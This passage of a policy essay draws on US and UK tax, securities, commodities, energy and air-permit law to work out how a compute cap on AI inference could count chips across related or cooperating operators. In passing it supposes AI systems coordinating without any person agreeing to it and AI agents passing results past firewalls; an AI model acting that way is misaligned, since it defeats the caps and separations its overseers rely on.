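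Congress removed the 80% requirement for section 1561 in 2004, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) reflects the change. Vogel's companies would be a controlled group today because their identical ownership is 77.49%. But the older test still applies under most other laws that use the definition, so the same two companies could share one accumulated earnings credit and still count as separate employers.

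An inference regulator would face similar limits if it tried to stretch a definition to cover a structure the legislature had not foreseen. US courts are now less likely to take the dissenters' view, because the Supreme Court in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In *Vogel*, the Court gave the regulation less weight partly because the Treasury had issued it under a general rulemaking power. The regulator would be in a stronger position if a statute expressly authorized it to define a group.

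The point about surprise also matters for a cap, because a company can't keep its group within a shared limit if it doesn't know who else is in the group.

### Working together without a majority

Professional firms found a gap in the ownership tests. Suppose four surgeons each set up a corporation, and each corporation owns a quarter of a partnership that runs a clinic and employs the nurses, so none has a majority. The surgeons could give themselves generous tax-favored pensions through their own corporations and leave the nurses out, because the pension rules compare benefits only among employees of the same employer.

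In 1980 Congress responded with section 414(m) of the Internal Revenue Code, which treats the members of an *affiliated service group* as one employer for many benefit rules. The surgeons' corporations and the clinic form such a group because each corporation is a partner in the clinic and regularly works with it to treat patients. The size of each corporation's stake doesn't matter. Section 414(m) also covers a company whose main business is managing one other organization, even if the two have no owners in common.

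A test that requires both an ownership stake and regular joint work would suit an inference cap better than a percentage alone. In the worked chain, Birch owns only 30% of Elm, too little for control under either the merger or the tax tests. A rule like section 414(m) would count their chips together if the two companies regularly ran models across both their clusters, but not if Birch only collected dividends.

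The management provision nearly covers the four clusters that different investors own and one firm runs under contract. But it applies to a company that manages one organization and that organization's affiliates, and the four LLCs might not be affiliates of one another. An inference statute would have to extend the rule to a manager with several unrelated clients.

The global minimum tax of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses company accounts to define a group. It sets a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with revenue of at least 750 million euros in two or more of the previous four years. A company belongs to the group if the ultimate parent includes its assets, income and expenses in the group's consolidated accounts, or leaves it out only because it is too small to matter or is up for sale.

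Under international accounting standards, a parent must consolidate a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, has a stake in those returns and can use its power to change them. A parent can meet this test with less than half of the votes. A compute regulator would benefit from starting with a list of companies that auditors already check every year, but the list would omit some ventures. Accounts do not normally consolidate a venture that two owners control jointly, so Cedar's 50,000 chips might appear in neither Alder's total nor Quarry's. The OECD has separate rules for some joint ventures, and a cap would need them too. The cap should not copy the OECD's revenue threshold, because a new laboratory with rich investors can run a very large cluster before it has many customers.

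### Dividing a compute allowance

When groups still shared the surtax exemption, each company received an equal part by default. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of amount of tax benefits* divided the exemption, by then $50,000, by the number of companies, so each company in a group of four received $12,500. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Apportionment of surtax exemption* allowed a group to adopt a different plan if every member consented and the shares totaled no more than $50,000. For 1975, Vogel Fertilizer gave the whole exemption to Vogel Popcorn.

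Suppose the firm with 300,000 H100s had to share one allowance of 100,000 among its four subsidiaries, each with 75,000 chips. If the allowance were divided equally, each subsidiary could run 25,000 chips and would have to leave 50,000 idle. The group might prefer to give 75,000 to one subsidiary, 25,000 to another and nothing to the other two.

With a fixed plan, the regulator would know who has to switch off chips. If the subsidiary with an allowance of 25,000 runs 40,000, it has broken its own limit, and the regulator can prove this without adding up the rest of the group. Requiring consent gives some protection to a subsidiary's minority shareholders, because the parent might otherwise give the subsidiary's allowance to a company they don't own. If the members can't agree, equal shares apply and the cap stays in force.

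Section 1563 also treats a company that would otherwise belong to two groups as a member of only one. Combined with the 50% test from merger review, this rule would put Cedar's chips in either Alder's total or Quarry's, but not both. That avoids double counting but would be risky under a cap. If the regulator assigned Cedar to Alder, Quarry could still run a system on its own 60,000 chips and Cedar's 50,000 while reporting only 60,000.

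The tax calendar would not work for an inference cap. Membership of a controlled group depends mainly on who belongs to it on December 31, and a company that has belonged for less than half of the year up to that date does not count. This is tolerable for an annual tax benefit, but under a cap, a subsidiary could run a very large system for five months, leave the group, and not be counted as a member that year. A compute plan would have to be in force before the chips were switched on, and any change would need a new filing first.

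A more basic mismatch is that Congress wanted each business to have one surtax exemption, while Aguirre's cap applies to one system. Treating the whole group as one business made sense for the tax, but under the cap it would be better to make companies share an allowance only when their chips serve the same system. If two of the firm's subsidiaries worked on one research program while the other two ran unrelated chat services, the research pair would share 100,000 chips and each chat service would have its own limit. Group membership would still determine who had to file the plan. The group could also bear the burden of showing that its systems were separate, since it has the records.

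### What an 80% line would miss

In the worked chain, Alder owns 70% of Birch, and Birch owns half of Cedar. The merger test puts all three together, but the tax tests give different answers depending on who owns Alder:

| Test | Companies counted with Alder | Total H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review, 50% | Birch and Cedar | 120,000 |
| Controlled group, Alder has thousands of small shareholders | None | 40,000 |
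| Controlled group, one person owns all of Alder | Birch | 70,000 |

Alder owns 70% of Birch, less than the 80% required of a parent company. But if one person owns all of Alder, attribution treats that person as owning 70% of Birch, which is enough for the brother-sister test. Alder's board has the same power over Birch whether or not one person owns Alder, so there is no good reason for a cap to treat the two cases differently. The 50% test from merger review would be a better rule for parent companies, with the brother-sister test added for individuals who own several companies together.

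The controlled-group rules also leave out most tax-exempt organizations and many foreign corporations. These exclusions make sense where a company doesn't pay the ordinary corporate tax, but under an inference cap, a developer could keep a cluster out of the total by putting it in a nonprofit or a foreign subsidiary.

Even the percentage can be hard to establish. The mining company Amax owned half of the aluminum producer Alumax, and a group of Japanese businesses owned the other half. Amax's shares carried extra votes, which on paper gave it the 80% of voting power needed to file a consolidated return. The courts held that it fell short because the Japanese group could block some important decisions. Amax lost a tax advantage, but under a cap with an 80% voting test, a parent would benefit from falling short. It could give outside investors a veto over mergers and the choice of chief executive,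 and still decide what the subsidiary's chips ran each day.

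## Securities law: when separate holders count as one group

If Quarry and Elm ran one model on all 140,000 of their chips, only an agreement would link the two companies, so neither the merger tests nor the tax tests would add their chips together. US securities law has covered such agreements since 1968, when Congress passed the Williams Act in response to a wave of hostile takeovers. The act added section 13(d) to the Securities Exchange Act. That section requires large shareholders to identify themselves to the market and counts shareholders who act together as one.

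### How three small holdings become a large one

The count begins with what each investor owns. Under Rule 13d-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (eCFR, *Determination of beneficial owner*), a *beneficial owner* is anyone who directly or indirectly has or shares the power to vote a share (voting power) or to sell it (investment power). A fund manager who decides how to vote clients' shares is therefore a beneficial owner, even though the clients paid for the shares. An investor who has the right to acquire a share within 60 days also counts as owning it.

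Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares must file a Schedule 13D, a report that states who the investor is, where the money came from and what the investor plans to do. Investors who don't seek to influence control of the company can usually file the much shorter Schedule 13G.

Under Section 13(d)(3), when two or more people act as a group "for the purpose of acquiring, holding, or disposing of securities", they count as one person who owns everything the members own. An SEC rule adds voting to these purposes.

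Suppose three unrelated funds each own 2 million of a company's 100 million shares. At 2% each, none of them has to file a report. On a Monday they agree to vote together to replace the board. They now count as one person with 6% and must file within five business days, by the following Monday, even though none of them has bought more shares. If only two of the funds agree, they hold 4% together and don't have to file. If all three merely think the shares are cheap and have no understanding with one another, they remain separate holders of 2% each.

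The group rule isn't needed if one manager votes for all three funds, because the manager then has voting power over 6% and must report it alone. Merger review has no equivalent rule, so funds under common management can avoid review. An inference statute could adapt the voting-power rule by counting each chip toward whoever has the power to decide what it runs. All 300,000 chips would then count toward the firm that operates four clusters for separate groups of investors, however the investors divided the profits.

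### What counts as acting together

A group can form even if no member buys more shares. In *GAF Corporation v. Milstein*, Judge Kaufman (1971) considered a claim against Morris Milstein and three of his children, who together held 10.25% of GAF's preferred shares, above the 10% reporting threshold at the time. The family had received the shares in a 1967 merger, before the Williams Act, and had bought no more of them. GAF alleged that the four later agreed to use their holdings to take control of the company.

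The trial judge dismissed the claim because the family had not acquired any preferred shares since the act took effect. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed, treating the alleged group as a separate person that acquired all its members' shares when they agreed to pool them. Four holders who pool 10.25% pose as great a threat to a company's management as one investor who buys 10.25% at once.

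The trial judge had also warned that it would be very hard to determine exactly when a group formed. Kaufman replied that GAF would have to prove its case on the evidence, and that a court choosing a remedy could allow for doubt about the exact date. The Milsteins objected that the rule would catch hundreds of families that run public companies. Kaufman disagreed, because managing a company together is different from agreeing to pool its shares.

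An inference cap would need the same rule about pooling, because Quarry and Elm could exceed it together without buying another chip.

An agreement is harder to prove than to allege. Hallwood was a real estate partnership whose units traded on a stock exchange. It had a "poison pill" defense, which would dilute the value of its units if any one investor or group acquired more than 15%. An investment firm called Gotham bought 14.82%. Three other investors held stakes of up to 9%, and Hallwood sued all four as an undisclosed group.

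Hallwood had a good deal of evidence. The investors had met and discussed the partnership over several years, and Gotham and another investor had begun a burst of buying in the same week. A magazine article described Gotham's use of similar tactics elsewhere. Hallwood also hired a private investigator, who posed as a potential investor. He testified that a representative of one defendant had told him of a Gotham-led plan to take over Hallwood, and he taped a conversation with a representative of another. The defendants said each had bought independently because the units were undervalued.

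In *Hallwood Realty Partners, L.P. v. Gotham Partners, L.P.* (2002), the appeals court upheld the trial judge's finding that there was no group. Judge Calabresi's opinion confirmed that an agreement can be informal and unwritten, and that circumstantial evidence can prove it. But a judge doesn't have to find a group just because enough factors on a list are present. The judge decides whether all the evidence together justifies an inference of collusion. Here the facts were consistent with either a secret plan or several investors separately noticing the same bargain.

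Holders who clearly cooperate still don't count as one group if their cooperation has the wrong purpose. In 2006 two hedge funds, TCI and 3G, came to believe that the railroad company CSX could be worth more under different policies. They bought CSX shares and also signed swap contracts with banks, under which a fund received the gains on a set number of shares as if it owned them and paid interest in return. The banks generally bought matching shares to protect themselves. TCI spread its swaps among several banks so that none would buy more than 5% of CSX's shares and have to report it.

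The funds disclosed that they were a group in December 2007. A trial judge found that they had formed one by February 13 of that year and had acted in concert. The Second Circuit's *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Investment Fund Management* (2011) sent the case back because this finding was too vague. The trial judge had found a group "with respect to CSX securities", but had not found that its purpose was to acquire them. He also had not separated the shares the funds owned outright from those the banks held. This distinction affected the disclosure deadline because the funds' own shares did not together pass 5% until April 2007.

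*CSX Decision Narrows Definition of Section 13(d) Groups* (2011), a commentary in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concluded that a plaintiff must now prove coordinated purchases. That probably overstates the ruling. The court told the trial judge to look for a purpose of acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of the shares, and it did not overrule *GAF*, where the alleged group had bought none of the preferred shares after forming.

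The decision came three years after the shareholder vote that the funds and CSX had fought over. The appeals court had let the funds vote their shares because shareholders had known about the group for six months before the vote. Judge Winter argued in a separate opinion for clearer rules, since investors gain little from long lawsuits about states of mind if the information is stale by the end. Delay would do more damage under an inference cap. Shareholders can still use a late disclosure when they vote, but finding that two laboratories exceeded a limit three years ago can't undo what their system computed.

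### The SEC's retreat on agreement

In February 2022 the SEC proposed to remove the reference to an agreement from Rule 13d-5, which says how a group's holdings count. The rule would instead have followed the statute and referred only to people who "act as" a group. Under a second proposal, if an investor about to file a Schedule 13D told others about the filing to get them to buy, and they bought because of the tip, all of them would have formed a group.

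Many investment firms and law professors objected that the first change would remove the need for an agreement. They feared that shareholders would stop talking to one another in case a court later treated a conversation as the start of a group. The SEC dropped both proposals in the final version, *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (October 2023). It said it had never meant to cover investors who had no agreement or understanding and did not act in concert.

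The SEC issued guidance instead. A group doesn't need an express agreement, but there must at least be signs of an informal arrangement or of coordination toward a common purpose concerning the shares. Similar actions or accidental contact alone do not prove a group. The guidance includes examples, which are easier to apply than the general test. The last column below is an attempt at a rough counterpart for each among AI operators.

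| What the investors do | Does the SEC see a group? | Rough counterpart under an inference cap |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange views about a company | No | Engineers from two laboratories discuss how to run models efficiently |
| Jointly submit a nonbinding shareholder proposal | No | Two laboratories publish a technical standard |
| Independently announce how they will vote | No | A laboratory announces which problem it will work on next |
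| Commit their votes to a common plan | This can show a group | Two laboratories commit chips to a shared task |
| Tip others about a coming filing to make them buy, and they do | Possibly, depending on the facts | A laboratory privately passes on partial results so that another will continue the computation, and it does |

The 2023 rules also shortened the deadline for an initial Schedule 13D from ten days to five business days. They confirmed that any member's purchase of more shares after the group forms counts as the group's, but transfers between members do not.

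The guidance was still in force in July 2026, when the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an independent research group, asked the SEC for a stricter test. Its *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining "Group" Status of Investors* (2026) argues that only an agreement to act together should create a group, and that investors who trade alike should not count as one without documented evidence of a "meeting of the minds". The requirement for documents would be new, although the letter presents its proposal as a return to the earlier standard. The court in *Hallwood* had already accepted unwritten agreements and circumstantial proof in 2002. Under an inference cap, operators could avoid such a test by making their agreements orally.

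Other recent changes affect related rules more than the group test itself. In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor who presses a company's management for specific changes may lose the right to file the short-form Schedule 13G, as BCLP's *Shareholder engagement by investors may trigger requirement to convert from Schedule 13G* (2025) explains. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposes to abolish the federal procedure for shareholder proposals, which the 2023 guidance uses as an example of harmless joint action.

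### Wolf packs

A *wolf pack* is a set of hedge funds that buy into the same company at about the same time, usually following a better-known activist. Each stays below 5% of the shares, and no one can prove they have an agreement. Together they may hold enough votes to force a change of management.

Those who want to treat packs as groups argue that packs harm the shareholders who sell to them. The share price tends to rise when an activist discloses a large stake, and the SEC cites a study that found an average abnormal return of about 7% around such filings. If the activist tips off friendly funds a few days earlier, they can buy at the old price from shareholders who don't know the disclosure is coming. The legal scholar John Coffee and the economist Darius Palia describe such gains as a transfer of wealth from the selling shareholders. Another argument for treating packs as groups is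 the original concern of the Williams Act, that control of a company can change hands before the market notices.

The argument against treating such investors as a group is that professional investors read the same reports and often reach the same conclusions. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation gives the example of a mutual fund and an activist who discuss a company's prospects, separately decide that they like it and both buy. It also describes an index fund that, for its own reasons, votes against the same director as an activist. If a regulator grouped the two, the index fund would have to file the long form and would look to the market like a party to a takeover. According to the committee, institutional investors have responded to the 2023 guidance by cutting back their conversations with activists or attending them in "listen only" mode.

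Regulators could settle much of the dispute without deciding who belongs to a pack. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor, proposed that the SEC forbid an activist who has reached a 5% stake from tipping others before filing. This would address the unfairness to sellers without restricting funds that found the opportunity themselves. It wouldn't stop a pack from gaining control by imitation, but a law that did would have to treat investors as one group because they agreed about a company.

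Wolf packs are less of a problem for an inference cap than for securities law. Shareholders' votes combine even if the shareholders never speak, because the company counts them all at the same meeting, whereas chips combine only when somebody connects them or divides a task among them. If five laboratories each build a 90,000-chip cluster after seeing a rival do it, they have built five separate systems, each within the cap. A regulator could safely ignore such imitation, unless AI systems begin to coordinate without any person having agreed to it.

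### The UK's presumptions

The UK Takeover Code, which the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers administers, uses the phrase *acting in concert* for people who cooperate, under a formal or informal agreement or understanding, to obtain or consolidate control of a company, or to frustrate a bid for it. The Code defines control as at least 30% of the voting rights, whether or not that is enough to run the company in practice.

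The consequences are much heavier than in the United States. An investor whose purchase takes a concert party's combined holding to 30% must normally offer to buy everybody else's shares. The offer must be in cash, or include a cash alternative, at no less than the highest price that anyone in the concert party paid in the previous 12 months. For example, if two allied investors hold 14% and 15% of a company worth £1 billion and one of them buys another 1%, they may have to pay about £700 million for the remaining 70%.

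The Code also makes proof easier by presuming that certain people are acting in concert unless they can show otherwise. The presumptions cover companies in the same group, a company and its directors, and a fund manager and the funds whose investments it controls. They also generally cover a company and a shareholder with 30% of its votes, a threshold raised from 20% in 2023. Birch owns 30% of Elm, so the two would have to convince the Panel that they were independent, even though neither US merger law nor the tax tests link them. The Panel also normally presumes that shareholders are in concert if they jointly call a meeting to take control of the board.

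A presumption puts the burden of proof on the parties who have the records. Two companies with separate staff and plans can usually show that they act independently more easily than an outsider can show a secret understanding between them. Parties who are unsure can ask the Panel before they buy, which matters when a mistake costs £700 million. An AI operator would have as much reason to seek a ruling before connecting its cluster to another.

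The Code is more lenient than *GAF* about existing holdings. If investors who bought independently later start acting together and jointly hold more than 30%, the Panel will not normally require an offer until one of them buys more. An inference cap could not copy this, because Quarry and Elm could then run their joint system indefinitely as long as neither added chips. The Code's way of assigning responsibility would be more useful. The duty to bid falls first on the person whose purchase took the group past 30%, though the Panel can extend it to other leading members. Under a similar rule, if Elm connected its 80,000 chips to a system that Quarry was already running on 60,000, Elm would have to disconnect 40,000.

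### Applying the group test to pooled chips

An inference statute could treat two or more operators as one if they act together, under a formal or informal agreement, to run one AI system. This rule would cover Quarry and Elm, as well as independent laboratories that divide a project between their clusters.

The purpose has to be specific, as *CSX* shows. AI laboratories already lobby, set standards and share safety research together, but none of this makes their deployments one system. If a statute referred only to "concerted action", a court would have to decide which kinds of cooperation mattered, and operators would have to guess its decision before deploying anything.

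Even the phrase "running one AI system" doesn't settle how to count operators who split a problem and combine their answers at the end. Suppose Quarry and Elm each search half of a billion candidate molecules and exchange results only when they finish. Under Aguirre's causal definition, they are running two systems, of 60,000 and 80,000 chips, but a test based on purpose could count them as one operation of 140,000 chips. That test might depend on whether each operator agreed to do a particular part of one computation and whether any of them is entitled to the combined result.

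Whether the molecule search *should* count as one depends on the aim of the cap. Aguirre worries about systems that work too fast for people to supervise, and two separate searches whose results people check are no harder to supervise together than apart. If the cap is also meant to limit how much work a single project can do, the case for adding the searches together is much stronger. But the rule would then need careful wording, because hundreds of laboratories may share the goal of curing a disease without having divided any computation among them.

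Proving that holders acted together is the greater difficulty. Under section 13(d), the company whose shares the group holds can sue, and Kaufman thought it the best enforcer because it watches trading in its own stock and has a stake in the outcome. No company is in that position when firms pool chips. A competitor might want to complain, but it can't see inside another firm's data center. Hallwood lost its case even with years of trading records, a strong motive and a taped conversation.

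A regulator would therefore need presumptions like the UK's, tied to facts it can check. It could presume that operators are acting together if a high-speed link joins their clusters, or if a contract entitles one to the results of the other's computation. The operators could rebut this with logs showing that they ran separate jobs. The presumption would cover some innocent links, such as a connection that one company keeps as a backup, and each mistaken finding would leave chips idle. Position limits on commodity futures are also true ceilings, and they count traders who act under an agreement together, so there is at least some precedent for using an acting-in-concert test with a hard cap.

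The filing deadline would also have to change. Shareholders can report a group five business days after forming it because they usually hold their shares for months. Two laboratories could pool their chips on Monday, finish a large computation on Thursday and disconnect before a report was due. Laboratories would therefore have to register a pool before connecting it, and each member would be responsible for the registration. The regulator could then penalize an unregistered connection without proving what the parties meant to do with it.

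## Position limits, power plants and emissions: summing under a cap

Merger and securities rules mostly determine who has to file a form. A position limit is closer to an inference cap because it sets a maximum number of futures contracts that a speculator can hold. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of something, such as corn, at a set price on a later date. Congress authorized the limits because very large speculative holdings can cause sudden price swings. In 2018, for example, a speculator could hold no more than 33,000 corn contracts across all delivery months. Businesses can exceed the limit if they use futures to protect themselves against price changes in goods they produce or need.

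The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets the federal position limits. A 2021 rule extended them from nine commodities to 25, according to the CFTC's *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022), but did not change the method of adding up related traders' positions. The current method dates from the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016).

### Four reasons to add positions together

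Section 150.4, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* (2018), first requires anyone who directly or indirectly controls the trading in an account to count all of its positions. A manager who trades for ten clients therefore normally has a single limit for all ten combined.

Ownership is a separate ground for counting positions together. Someone who owns 10% or more of a firm or an account must count all of its positions, even without any say in its trading.

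People who act under an express or implied agreement count as one person. This applies to their ownership stakes as well as their positions, so two such people who each own 6% of a trading firm count as a single 12% owner.

The last ground is *substantially identical trading strategies*. A person who holds positions through several accounts or funds with much the same strategy must add those positions together, in proportion to the person's share of each account or fund. Sidley, a law firm, gives the example of a fund and its twin in the Cayman Islands. Without this rule, an investor could build a large position through many funds while owning less than 10% of each.

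In the worked chain, Elm's 80,000 chips would count toward Alder under the 10% test, because Alder owns 70% of Birch and Birch owns 30% of Elm. Alder's total would rise from 120,000 chips under the merger test to 200,000, twice the cap, although Alder may have no influence over what Elm runs.

SIFMA AMG, which represents asset managers, made a similar objection when the CFTC was revising the rule. It called the 10% threshold arbitrary and far too broad, and pointed out that merger review presumes control only at 50%. It also argued that passive investors usually know very little about the trading of the companies they own. The CFTC lets owners who meet the threshold show that a firm trades independently, and without that option the objection would be strong.

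A limit is also weaker when it applies separately in each place. For cash-settled natural gas contracts, the federal limit in the delivery month applies separately to each exchange, with another limit for private trades. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by a futures industry association, calculates that one trader could hold 8,000 such contracts across four markets, each with a limit of 2,000. An inference cap that applied separately to each data center or cloud provider would have the same weakness, because an operator could get another full allowance by renting chips elsewhere.

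### How an owned firm gets its own limit

An owner with a stake of 10% or more in a firm need not count that firm's positions if the two meet five conditions of independence. The second column lists what each condition might mean for two AI companies with the same parent.

| Condition for traders | Possible counterpart for AI operators |
|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's trading decisions | Neither can see the other's jobs or results |
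| They use separately developed, independent trading systems | Each has its own software for assigning work to chips |
| Written procedures, security measures and separate locations keep trading data apart | They have separate networks, storage and passwords |
| They share no employees who control trading | No shared employee or AI agent decides what the chips run |
| Risk systems do not reveal trades or strategy to the other's traders | Safety staff can monitor both, but cannot pass results between them |

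The condition on risk systems is useful for AI because it allows some central oversight. A parent could keep one safety team with access to every deployment, and its subsidiaries could still count separately if that team had no part in assigning work.

The condition on separately developed systems is harder to carry over, because subsidiaries of an AI laboratory would usually run the same model and a literal version would deny almost all of them the exemption. Traders who use the same trading system tend to buy and sell at the same time and move the price together. Two copies of a model that answer unrelated questions have no such combined effect, so the table applies the condition to the software that assigns work.

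The firewalls are fairly ordinary office measures. FIA recommends blocking traders' logins to the other firm's systems, seating the two firms' traders separately and training staff regularly. The exchange group CME requires a senior officer to certify that the firms meet the conditions for an exemption. ICE Futures U.S. also asks for an organizational chart and a copy of the procedures. Knowingly making a false statement in an application is a felony. A firewall for AI would have to restrict the models as well as the staff, since two agents with access to the same files could exchange results even if their human operators never spoke.

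An owner has to vouch only for the practices of the owned firm that it knows or should know about. That is fair to Birch, which may have no right to inspect Elm's data centers. But under an inference cap, a majority owner could keep its subsidiary's chips out of the total by choosing not to ask about them, so only minority owners should have this protection.

Another exemption covers an owner that might break the law by sharing the information needed to add up the positions. The owner must file a legal memorandum explaining the risk and must not actually know the other firm's positions. AI companies could easily have this problem. If Alder and Elm compete, antitrust law may limit what they can tell each other about their operations, and neither can stay within a shared cap without knowing how much of it the other is using.

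### The staff relief of 2017 to 2026

The CFTC has applied section 150.4 less strictly than its text suggests. In August 2017 the CFTC's market oversight staff issued a *no-action letter*, which is a promise not to recommend enforcement in stated circumstances, and extended it in 2019 and 2022. In June 2025 three trade associations, FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025), wrote to the staff about the relief, which was due to expire that August. The staff extended it again in July. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) explains that the latest extension lasts until a new rule on the subject takes effect. In March 2026 FIA was still asking the CFTC to write the relief into section 150.4.

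Under the relief, an owner relying on an exemption has to give notice only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then has five business days to do so. This is tolerable in futures markets because large traders already report their positions, so officials can spot a suspicious total and ask about it. An inference regulator would need comparable data to know whom to ask.

The staff also narrowed the independence conditions to derivatives trading, the activity that the limits cover. The conditions under an inference cap should likewise cover only inference. Alder's directors should be able to discuss Birch's budget without losing the exemption, as long as they don't coordinate what the two companies' chips do.

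The change to the identical-strategies test is less attractive because it adds proof of motive to what had been a comparison of trading strategies. Staff will now enforce the test only against someone who uses identical strategies to willfully circumvent the limits.

### The Hunts' soybeans

The brothers Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt entered the soybean market in mid-1976, when no trader could hold futures on more than 3 million bushels. By August each brother was regularly at the limit. Judge Swygert's opinion in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al.* (1979) describes what happened next.

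By January 1977 each brother held 3 million bushels for March delivery, bought in almost the same amounts on almost the same dates. Over the next six weeks, the brothers each made eight trades on the same days, through the same broker and at nearly identical prices. An employee of the family's energy company prepared statements that combined the brothers' holdings and profits.

On February 25, with both brothers at the limit, Nelson Bunker ordered 750,000 bushels in his son's name. A week later he ordered another 750,000 for accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children couldn't afford the contracts, so he paid for them with interest-free transfers from his own account. In early March William Herbert and his wife transferred their interests in a company, Hunt Holdings, to their three sons. Within a week one of the sons was buying soybeans, personally and through the company,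 partly with his father's money.

By April 14 the family held 10.8 million bushels for May delivery, 7.7 million for July and 5.2 million for August. The total of 23.7 million was almost eight times the limit of 3 million for one person. The CFTC sued the brothers, five of their children and Hunt Holdings, who could have held 24 million bushels between them if each had had a separate limit.

The trial court found that the family had acted in concert, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The CFTC didn't have to prove that the Hunts meant to move prices or exceed the limit. The family also challenged the limit, arguing that large speculative positions don't cause price swings. The court deferred to the CFTC because the agency had considered the question and had evidence for its view. The same two rulings would help an inference regulator, which could then enforce a cap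 without showing that a particular system was dangerous.

Judge Markey, who dissented in part, accepted the finding of a violation but called the evidence of an agreement feeble. Some of the children had sold when their fathers bought, and the CFTC conceded that the family's trades had not affected the market. He also argued that people can't act in concert without knowing it. He warned that if courts didn't require some understanding between the traders, officials could add up any two traders' positions afterwards and declare a violation.

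The case against the Hunts still seems much stronger than the one that failed in *Hallwood*. The *Hallwood* investors had bought the same units at similar times, but the Hunts also helped pay for one another's purchases, and Nelson Bunker's children had no part in the first trades made in their names. An inference regulator could look for similar signs, such as one company paying for another's chips or scheduling its jobs.

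The combined statements are more ambiguous evidence. The trial court had treated centralized reports as evidence of acting in concert, but Markey noted that nobody could hold the family to a joint total of 3 million bushels without them. AI companies that share an allowance would likewise need to compare their usage. The law should expressly exclude reports made only to comply with the cap as evidence of acting in concert.

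The remedy came too late to affect the soybean positions. The CFTC sued within two weeks of warning the family, but the Hunts held the disputed contracts to their natural end. Almost two years after the suit began, the appeals court ordered an injunction against future violations. It also sent back the question of whether the Hunts should give up their profits, because it was unclear how to calculate the illegal part or whom to pay. An inference regulator would need the power to disconnect chips while a case was pending.

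Position limits still apply without any test of intent, both during the trading day and at its close. FIA notes that in October 2025 CME fined a retail trader $20,000 for exceeding a limit within the day, even though the trader made no profit from it. For timing, position limits are a better model for an inference cap than the tax rules, which mostly depend on who belongs to a group on December 31.

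### Power plants: common ownership and distance

All contracts for the same commodity affect the same market, so it makes sense to add them up wherever the traders are. Chips in separate systems don't combine in that way. A closer model for an inference cap is a rule that requires both common control and an actual connection between the operations, which is called a *link test*.

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) generally requires utilities to buy electricity from certain small producers. A renewable plant qualifies only if its capacity is 80 megawatts or less, so the developer of a large wind farm has an incentive to describe it as several small ones. Under the eCFR's *Criteria for qualifying small power production facilities*, officials add together the capacities of plants that have the same owner or affiliated owners, use the same energy resource and stand on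 the same site.

For years the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) treated plants within one mile of each other as one site. Landowners and utilities argued over whether plants farther apart were always separate or could still be challenged. Stoel Rives' *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor* reports that FERC sided with the developers and counted such plants as separate. A developer could then get a second 80-megawatt allowance by leaving slightly more than a mile between two groups of turbines.

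FERC changed the test in *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements Implementation Issues* (2020). Suppose one company owns two 60-megawatt solar farms. If they are a mile apart or less, they count as one 120-megawatt plant and don't qualify. If they are ten miles apart or more, they always count as separate. In between, FERC presumes that they are separate, but projectfinance.law's *PURPA overhauled* explains that a utility can try to prove otherwise by showing common characteristics. Shared control equipment or a shared grid connection would be relevant. Taft's *Revision of PURPA Regulations in FERC Order 872 May Create New Regulatory* says the developer can also defend itself before anyone objects.

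FERC's three zones could work for AI with network links in place of distance. Companies can link data centers that are far apart, and two rivals may rent space in the same building with no connection between their machines. Affiliated clusters with no connection would always count as separate, and those joined by a dedicated high-speed link would count as one. The regulator would presume that affiliated clusters with only an ordinary internet connection were separate unless logs showed that they were working on the same task.

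Many of the difficult cases might fall in the middle zone. A bandwidth threshold would catch a large model split between two sites, which usually requires moving a great deal of data, but it would miss AI agents that cooperate by exchanging text, since a 1,000-word report takes up only a few kilobytes.

An inference cap shouldn't copy the requirement that plants use the same energy resource. The obvious counterpart is a requirement that deployments use the same model, which a developer could evade too easily by retraining one copy slightly or pairing two different models in one system.

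### Air permits and the Meadowbrook letter

Under the US Clean Air Act, a large new source of pollution needs a stricter permit than a small one. For many industries the threshold is 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and for some it is 100. To stop companies from dividing a plant on paper, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds up emissions from operations that are under common control, stand on adjoining or adjacent land and belong to the same major industrial group. These thresholds trigger extra duties rather than cap emissions, but they create much the same incentive to split a plant as a cap would.

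In 2018 the EPA narrowed the meaning of control in this test. Meadowbrook Energy planned to process gas from the Keystone landfill in Pennsylvania, and the state asked whether the two operations should count as one source. EPA officials had previously considered many kinds of ties, including contracts, shared staff and one business's dependence on another. In a letter dated April 30, the agency defined control as the power to dictate decisions that could affect whether air pollution rules applied to the other business or whether it complied with them. A business that depends on its neighbor for raw material can still make those decisions itself. The EPA concluded that Meadowbrook and Keystone should count separately, although Pennsylvania, which issues its own permits, had the final say.

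An inference statute could define control in the same way, as the power to decide how many chips a system uses and what they connect to. This would cover the firm that manages four clusters for separate groups of investors. It would leave out an investor who receives half the profits but cannot affect what the machines run. It would also avoid the EU merger rule that economic dependence can occasionally amount to control, since that rule might make a chip supplier responsible for its customers.

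The definition has a gap where two owners share control equally. Alder and Quarry can each block decisions at Cedar, but neither can dictate them alone, so Cedar's 50,000 chips might not count toward either owner's total. A cap would have to treat owners who must agree on these decisions as controlling the venture together. The regulator should also ask who can replace the person in charge of the chips. Otherwise, a parent company could give a subsidiary's manager full authority on paper and dismiss anyone who used it.

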